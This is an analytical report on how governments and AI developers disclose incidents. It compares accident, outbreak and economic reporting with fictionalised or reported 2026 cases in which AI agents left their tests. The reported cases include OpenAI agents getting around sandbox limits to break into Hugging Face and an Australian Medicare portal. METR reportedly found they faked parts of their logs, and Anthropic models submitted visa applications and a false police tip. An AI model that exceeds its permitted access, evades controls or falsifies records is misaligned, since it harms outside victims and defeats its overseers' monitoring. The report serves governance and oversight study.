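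A shared technical fault could explain this, but the timing made many people suspicious. A station that reports every day and then stops gives outsiders more information than a government that never promised to report, as the theory of disclosure would predict. Still, the gap hid whatever the filters had collected during the days that mattered most. A Norwegian station found tiny amounts of radioactive iodine that week, but Norway's authorities could not link it to the explosion.

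### Outbreak news from outside governments

No instrument detects a new disease from across a border, but doctors, patients and journalists notice outbreaks, and in the 1990s two services began to collect what they wrote. ProMED, an email service started in 1994, takes reports from local media, observers and officials, and expert moderators check them. The Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) gathers online news in nine languages and sorts it for analysts.

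The Transparency Policy Project credits outside reports with exposing SARS. Phone and internet messages from Guangdong and reports on ProMED led the WHO to question China. The WHO's rules did not formally let it use such reports until four years later.

These services raise the chance that outsiders discover an event, which is d in the formula for when states report. Earlier discovery also makes silence less valuable, because a state that expects to keep its secret for a week can avoid only a week of lost trade.

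The services work less well where people cannot speak freely, since a government that controls the press can lower d again. They can also fail for mundane reasons. GPHIN found Chinese reports of an unusual flu outbreak in November 2002, months before SARS became widely known, but only part of the information was available in English. After Canadian managers began to require senior approval for GPHIN's alerts, it sent none for more than a year from May 2019, including when COVID-19 began. ProMED ran short of money in 2023, and some of its moderators stopped work in protest.

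### How late is the news?

These services also give researchers dates to compare with official ones. Chan and colleagues (2010) used them to study 281 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues extended the work to 347 outbreaks in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (2016). They started from outbreaks on the WHO's public list and searched ProMED, GPHIN and a third service, HealthMap, for the earliest sign of each.

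In the longer study, the median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to become public. The WHO published its own report after 49 days. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* discusses the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response.

Delays became shorter over the period, and discovery improved about twice as fast as public communication. After the new health regulations took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The article calls this an 84% reduction in delay, which is too strong, because the typical delay would fall by about 46% if the daily chance of discovery were constant. The chance of public communication did not change significantly. The regulations may explain little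 of even the gain in discovery, because the break was sharper when Kluberg and colleagues divided the data at June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect.

The results by type of government are more suggestive. The study scored governments on a standard scale from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy. The last column below shows the difference between the two medians.

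| Democracy score | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| −2 to 0 | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| −10 to −3 | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest but then took the longest to make them public, which would be consistent with concealment. However, Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across the democracy scores, and the groups also differ in their diseases and regions. "Discovery" could also mean a patient's first visit to a hospital, long before any official understood what was happening. The sample came from the WHO's list, so it excludes any outbreak that stayed hidden from the WHO.

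Governments may report disease outbreaks late because they did not know about them or did not want to disclose them. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) tried to separate these explanations using data on how promptly outbreaks were reported from 1996 to 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness plays a part. Governments have reason to be unwilling because reporting can lead other countries to restrict trade or travel, as about a quarter of states did in response to swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. Researchers cannot observe willingness, so they have to infer it from how much a country stood to lose, and countries with more to lose may differ in other ways.

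Following the same countries through a change in incentives avoids part of this problem. Laxminarayan and colleagues did this for meningitis in 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, but they relied on the countries' own reports. Reported cases fell after Mecca's new rules, which could mean that governments hid more cases or that vaccinated pilgrims brought home less disease.

### Lights at night

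Economic statistics, though unrelated to accidents, provide the clearest measurement of how far states distort what they report about themselves. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, showed how satellite images of lights at night could improve growth estimates for countries with poor records. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used night lights to check for exaggerated growth figures in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013.

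The test compares how much economic growth governments report for the same increase in light. Suppose a democracy whose lights grow by 10% typically reports 3% economic growth. Martinez's results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy with the same increase in light would report about 4%.

The gap could also arise if autocracies' economies produce more value with less light. Martinez controlled for many such differences, but the pattern of the gap is more persuasive evidence of exaggeration than the controls are. An earlier version of the paper, Martinez (2018), found that the gap widened in years of low growth and before elections, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that autocracies did not inflate figures that outsiders could check, such as foreign trade. The excess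 was in investment and government spending, for which no other party keeps a matching record.

The 35% figure compares autocracies with democracies, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both. It is also an average across many countries, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year. Exaggerating good news every year is easier than hiding a sudden disaster. But the result about trade figures fits the theory that states are more honest when they expect someone to check. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that observers could use this effect by correcting official figures with satellite data until governments find it worthwhile to improve them.

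### When self-reporting improves

Human rights treaties show that self-reporting can be useful even without instruments, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. Governments that join the main treaties must report on their own conduct every two to five years. Committees of independent experts question government officials in Geneva and publish recommendations.

Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, examined several decades of reports under four of these treaties and found that the reports had become more thorough and more candid. In related work, they found that states that report more often go on to treat people better, for example by torturing less, even though they start out no better than states that don't report. Richer states are more likely to report, but undemocratic states and those with poor records do not systematically avoid reporting.

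Creamer and Simmons think the process works because officials learn to collect information, and because domestic journalists and campaigners use the reports to demand change. They say that the 2020 article does not test these causes. Many governments still do not report at all, and others leave out anything that would embarrass them. A state's decision to improve may also lead it to report more often, and its improvement would then be hard to distinguish from an effect of the reports.

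The process also depends on campaign groups, which the state does not control. They send the committees "shadow reports" with their own accounts of the same country, and these have become more common. A government that expects one has less to gain from a false report. Repeated self-reporting therefore seems to improve when someone else is also reporting. But the improvement takes years, and the reports concern conditions that last for years. A state that must warn its neighbours about a reactor fire has to report accurately the first time.

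### What could work for AI

Physical instruments will help least with AI. They detected ruthenium and CFC-11 because the wind carried the material to places the state did not control. Satellites can detect a data centre and the heat it gives off, but heat shows only how much computing is going on and reveals little about what it produces. If an AI agent breaks into other computers, its victims could pool their records as the laboratories in the Ring of Five did. Tracing the agent to its source may still be harder than tracing airborne material, because an agent can send its traffic through rented servers in several countries.

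Statistical studies need many comparable events. Suppose a new law raised the share of AI incidents that developers report within a month from 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 93 incidents from before the law and 93 from after it. Kluberg and colleagues had 347 outbreaks worldwide over 19 years. The serious AI incidents known so far come from a handful of companies, and one company's incidents may share the same cause or the same lawyers, so each provides less information than a separate outbreak would.

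Open-source surveillance should carry over better, since it needs only people who notice something and a place to write about it. Martinez's result about trade figures should too. If developers and governments are more careful with facts that someone else also records, a reporting rule will work better when it requires facts of that kind, such as the time an agent entered another company's network. Outside evaluators and employees can supply the second record for some of what happens inside a company.

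With two separate lists of incidents, researchers could estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers' list contains two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If it also contains two-thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total, and 10 of them appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find an incident that developers report than one they hide. In practice, both lists will tend to include spectacular breakouts and omit quiet ones, which makes the estimate too low. No such pair of lists exists for AI, so for now researchers have to study its incidents one at a time.

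## The AI incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly strayed from their assigned tests into other organisations' systems. For a few of these incidents, the people involved have given enough dates to work out who knew at each stage, and for how long. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's first account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the breach of an Australian government website using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. Most of the dates for the false tip to the Philadelphia police come from a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

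A dash marks a missing date or fact.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | A government was told | Publication | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | OpenAI |
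| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July | – |
| Google's Gemini models enter outside systems | – | – | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

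The April date for the earliest test comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If that date is right, at least 91 days passed between the test and Anthropic's announcement. The delay was longer for the first visa application, between 131 and 161 days, depending on when in May the model filed it.

Three of the cases have enough dates to divide the delay into stages, counted here in days.

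| Incident | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Telling the victim to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 54 | 29 | 14 | 97 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

The Hugging Face figures measure the time until OpenAI's own announcement. The Medicare figures use Australian time, so they differ slightly from those in the press. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, which was the date in San Francisco when the agent got in, but it was already early on 19 June in Australia. Counted in a single time zone, the interval was 83 days.

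In all three cases, the longest stage came before the developer knew anything. If OpenAI had emailed Australia within three days of 12 August, the warning would have come 57 days after the breach instead of 83. If Anthropic had been as quick with the police, they would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. Prompt notification would have helped in both cases, but most of the time had already gone. (OpenAI may also have found the Medicare breach before 12 August, which is only the date by which its security team had written it down.)

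### Hugging Face: the victim speaks first

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off and without direct access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get help with the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that pick out suspicious activity from routine activity. It fixed the security flaw, reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records looked like an attack in progress. The investigators then switched to a model they could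 run on their own computers.

OpenAI read the announcement and, by its own account, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Both accounts could be right if the first message was a routine query that never reached Wolf. Either way, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

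An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the test, where agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

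OpenAI (2026) said in that first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement did not mention that the alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after the victim had described it publicly. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relays the news agency's account that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI.

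OpenAI had also had earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several that appear in the company's own technical report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting onto the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop.
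- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

The table's date of 20 July is therefore when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. Some employees had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. The technical report says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On the first day at Chernobyl, too, people at the plant had facts that their superiors lacked, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone at OpenAI sent their superiors reassuring accounts to protect themselves.

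Outsiders have been unable to establish what OpenAI knew before 20 July. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the earlier warning signs and the week when OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that their review did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley accused the company of knowing about this behaviour and letting the tests continue. The alert of 27 June supports part of that charge, but doesn't show that anyone expected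 the agents to attack another company.

Once OpenAI had traced the intrusion, it told the victim the same day and the public the next. That was fast, particularly for a disclosure that may not have been required. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state laws arguably did not require a report at all. But silence would not have protected OpenAI for long. Hugging Face had already published its account and told law enforcement, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system in their records. In the formula for when states report, the chance of discovery was close to 1, so hiding the intrusion had little value.

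### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the chance of discovery was much lower. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal publishes aggregate figures for researchers. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

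Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face affair had led it to search its records of billions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia for another 29 days.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to tell Australia about the breach on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. The breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about it. If so, people at OpenAI had known for at least 20 days without informing the person best placed to pass on the news.

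At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI finally emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it also received hoaxes. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, explained what the model had done with it, and offered a briefing. It was accurate but read much like an ordinary bug report. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI's staff had used AI to write parts of the email and that people had checked the final version.

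The agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, so the hole stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, including at least 34 after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those 34 days, and the agency took the other five to read the email, confirm the problem and act. According to Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, the evidence available in September showed no broader compromise of the network, so the delay may have done no practical damage, though it could have done a great deal if the target had been more valuable.

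On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with reports on six incidents. It left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that the policy puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", so OpenAI may have been following its new policy. Still, readers of the six reports had no way of knowing that OpenAI had yet to disclose a seventh incident, which involved a foreign government.

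Albanese announced the breach himself on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to Altman in New York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and complained about the use of a generic email address. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from an Australian parliamentary committee in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the response was not good enough. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the victims, but had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

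This admission makes the case harder to explain by self-interest, because OpenAI told a government about a breach that the government had not found and might never have found. But OpenAI may have thought discovery more likely than it looks from outside, since many employees knew about the review, and a senator and several journalists were investigating the company. A leak after the Hugging Face affair would also have been far more damaging than a late confession. OpenAI may also have thought that the victims ought to know, and the dates fit either explanation.

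The review was also costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. The company was using its own models and around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of data. A developer with less money or less reason to look might not have found the same incident.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic also found its incidents by reviewing old tests. In one, a model was supposed to interact with randomly selected websites. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid filling in forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the contact fields blank.

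The police system flagged the message as spam, so no investigator received it. This prevented harm, but it also made the department less likely to look into where the message came from. Anthropic stopped the test once it discovered the tip. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said that the incidents it disclosed that week had "minimal real-world impact".

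The police complained of two months' delay in "detecting and reporting", but most of that delay came before detection and was a failure of monitoring. The company seems to have accepted this, since it cut off its models' internet access during internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. The nine days between discovery and notification were due to a decision, or at least a slow process, and are easier to criticise because a single phone call would have been enough to give notice.

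The visa case was similar. A State Department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. If Anthropic had noticed the first, it might have prevented the rest. The model did nothing technically difficult in either the visa or the police case. It filled in public forms, as thousands of people do every day, which left little for a security system to detect.

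According to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, Anthropic told the White House's AI task force on 9 October about what it had discovered in late September. It published its own report the same day, 11 days after discovering the police tip. The federal government therefore learned at most a few hours before the public, although the State Department may have heard earlier. The task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure from then on.

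### Governments as reporters

Australia's government criticised OpenAI for its delay, then took 14 days to tell the public. Documents released in November show how the government spent that time.

Services Australia's security team first read the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing the claim on Monday. It confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, rated the impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, held a formal meeting about the breach on Friday 18 September. The offices of the prime minister and deputy prime minister learned of it on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email.

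Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year, also learned of the breach on Saturday. That afternoon, someone in the minister's office had texted the agency to ask whether the institute was involved, and suggested advising it on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency was treating the breach as an ordinary cyber incident, so for nine days it had left out the body with the most relevant expertise.

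Gallagher said the government had not announced the breach sooner because it was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on Tuesday 22 September (WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). Albanese spoke two days later. Kwon offered much the same defence for OpenAI, that it wanted to be sure of the facts first. The defence is more convincing for the government, which had already taken the portal offline and whose emails show people working on the problem through most of the fortnight. OpenAI's 29 days are harder to judge from outside.

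But some officials were also thinking about publicity. On 18 September, after reading about OpenAI's six incident reports, an employee in Gallagher's office asked whether the company would publish the Medicare case too. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, later texted that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without "mutual agreement". The agency had respectable reasons to ask, since it was still checking its logs. But the government had itself been told too late, and it was now asking the developer to keep quiet. If OpenAI had agreed and the government had then decided to say nothing, the public might never have heard about the case.

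The government's first account also needed correcting. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared to have been "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The first account probably reflected what officials knew at the time, as early accounts usually do. But two weeks of checking had not produced a complete account, which is a reason not to wait for one.

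American agencies varied in how open they were. Philadelphia's police published their own statement, with dates and criticism. Anthropic's report did not name the other public bodies involved. Those affected had asked the company not to, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays Bloomberg. A government office named as a victim in a developer's report may worry about looking careless. The White House confirmed that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on the Hugging Face case, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The White House did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether he learned of OpenAI's role before the public did.

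The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a better record. When models took unsanctioned actions during its tests in July, it promptly reported what they had done. Unlike Services Australia, it did not have to wait for a company to explain what had happened, because it was running the tests. Its job is also to find and describe this kind of behaviour, whereas the same news is embarrassing for a welfare agency with an old website. One prompt report from a specialist body is weak evidence of what the British government would do if an agent broke into a ministry.

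### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The table has six rows, but OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. Most of those organisations have not appeared in the news. The famous cases are therefore a small part of what even one company has admitted to its victims, and they are probably not typical, since journalists pay more attention to governments and well-known companies.

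The true delays are also likely to be longer than those in the table, because an incident is added only after someone discloses it, and the slowest disclosures are still missing. Suppose ten incidents happen in July, and companies disclose five after one month and the other five after six months. Someone counting in October would find only the first five and calculate an average delay of one month, when the true average is three and a half.

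Every developer in the table is American, and three companies account for all six rows. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records, and a company that searches will find more incidents than a company that doesn't, so the table does not show that these three companies' agents misbehave more than others. The absence of Chinese companies could mean that they had no such incidents, that they did not look, or that they or their government kept quiet. Outsiders have found some traces on their own. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, recorded agents that appeared to be linked to OpenAI trying and failing to attack the US Education Department's website. But an attempt that leaves no obvious sign on the victim's side can easily go unrecorded.

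For the same reason, a company's statement that it has found nothing is hard to interpret. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had found no cases in Australia like OpenAI's. OpenAI could have said the same in July, a month after its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

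## AI reporting rules tested against incidents

No American law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose the incidents of 2026. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Under narrower rules, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. But these rules may not apply when a company finds alarming behaviour in a test.

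California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the European Union, China and the White House have their own rules or demands. A dash marks a point that is still open.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | Non-EU countries with a confidentiality agreement | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
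| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, including some security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office | As above | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Optional, to state bodies and the federal government | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
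| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of models above the same size | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | DIGIT, an office in the state's financial regulator; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Optional | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China's cyber-incident rules | Organisations that run networks in China | Cyber incident above a set level of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure | Serious cases go up to national authorities | Penalties under existing cyber law |
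| White House demand, October 2026 (no statute behind it) | AI developers | Incidents | Immediately | White House AI task force | – | – |

The California row follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The other rows rely mainly on summaries by lawyers, researchers and journalists.

New York's legislators brought their final text closer to California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls its shorter deadline of 72 hours a marked departure. According to Infobae (2026), the clock starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the regulator may pass reports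 on. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

California and New York require little detail in incident reports. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York.

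The EU rules have the opposite weakness, with a serious penalty but a vague deadline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a duty has no stated period, there is no point at which anyone can breach it. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, signatories commit to a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They also promise to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and public databases.

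China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they come from Cyberspace Administration of China rules, in force since November 2025, that were written for damage to networks and data. Another set of Chinese rules requires providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users. Neither set would require a developer to report a dangerous capability it found in testing.

The White House demand is the hardest to assess. Companies have to guess what counts as an incident until the official in charge of designing a reporting process finishes, and a company that guesses wrong would not be breaking any statute.

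### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria of this kind pick out the right events. They first built their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It consists of eight questions, which assessors ask in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as many exclude military uses?
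3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
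7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Otherwise, the answers lead to one of three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

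Gomez and colleagues then walked ten incidents through the questions.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude; sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
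| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework handled sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign well, but had more trouble with harm that builds up gradually. The deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated only after the assessors grouped many small cases together. Even then, neither reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions, so both results seem to have depended on judgement.

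The school shooting was arguably the clearest case in which a company should have sent an alert. But the framework excluded it because the AI system had not helped cause the attack and could only have revealed it.

The test is limited because Gomez and colleagues built the framework, chose the incidents and judged the answers. There is no outside standard for which incidents deserved escalation, so a "correct" result is one that they agreed with. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest exercises with a wider group. All ten incidents also predate the breakouts of summer 2026. The exercise is better evidence of where a rule's wording causes trouble than of how often any rule would work.

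Gomez and colleagues used it to identify four faults in existing rules, including the EU AI Act and SB 53:

- **Waiting for harm.** Most triggers require confirmed harm, even for dangers that a developer can see coming.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** Grok's users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image would count as a catastrophe, and SB 53 has no provision for adding them up.
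- **Thresholds that people cannot apply.** The EU Act covers infringements of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer cannot check against a log. California's thresholds are clear but very high. EU rules for banks fall in between, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.
- **Looking only for events.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 of its weekly users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no start date and no end. Gomez and colleagues would monitor its rate and require a report when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

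The last remedy needs a baseline, which only the developers have the data to set.

### Stolen weights and weapons assistance

The first fault matters most for warnings, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" defined in SB 53 require harm to have already occurred. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that "results in death or bodily injury". Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

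Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on day 0 and the developer discovers the theft on day 3. The thief removes the safeguards and sells the model, and on day 200 a buyer uses it in an attack that kills someone. The developer has nothing to report on day 3 because nobody has been injured. It may have nothing to report on day 200 either, since it cannot see what a stolen copy is doing and may never connect the death with the theft. If the theft itself had to be reported, California would know by day 18 and have 182 days before the attack to look for the thief and warn likely targets.

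The same problem arises when an AI system helps a user with a weapon, because the developer cannot see what the user does afterwards. Gomez and Machado (2026) warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone can confirm the harm.

The gap in California's act is slightly wider than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote a definition from the act's whistleblower section, which also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage. The section on companies' reports leaves out property damage.

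Legislators amended the law to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Yet the act's preamble justifies reporting as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same sentence. A new capability that has not yet hurt anyone would rarely meet the reporting triggers that follow.

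The EU's Code of Practice does better here, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. But the commitment is voluntary, and nearly all the events that the AI Act itself lists as serious incidents qualify only if they cause harm.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that legislators had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

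Three of the four triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth applied. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), divided it into three conditions.

The rule requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

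The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had not set out to see whether they would deceive it. (Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the act excludes only tests designed to produce the deception.)

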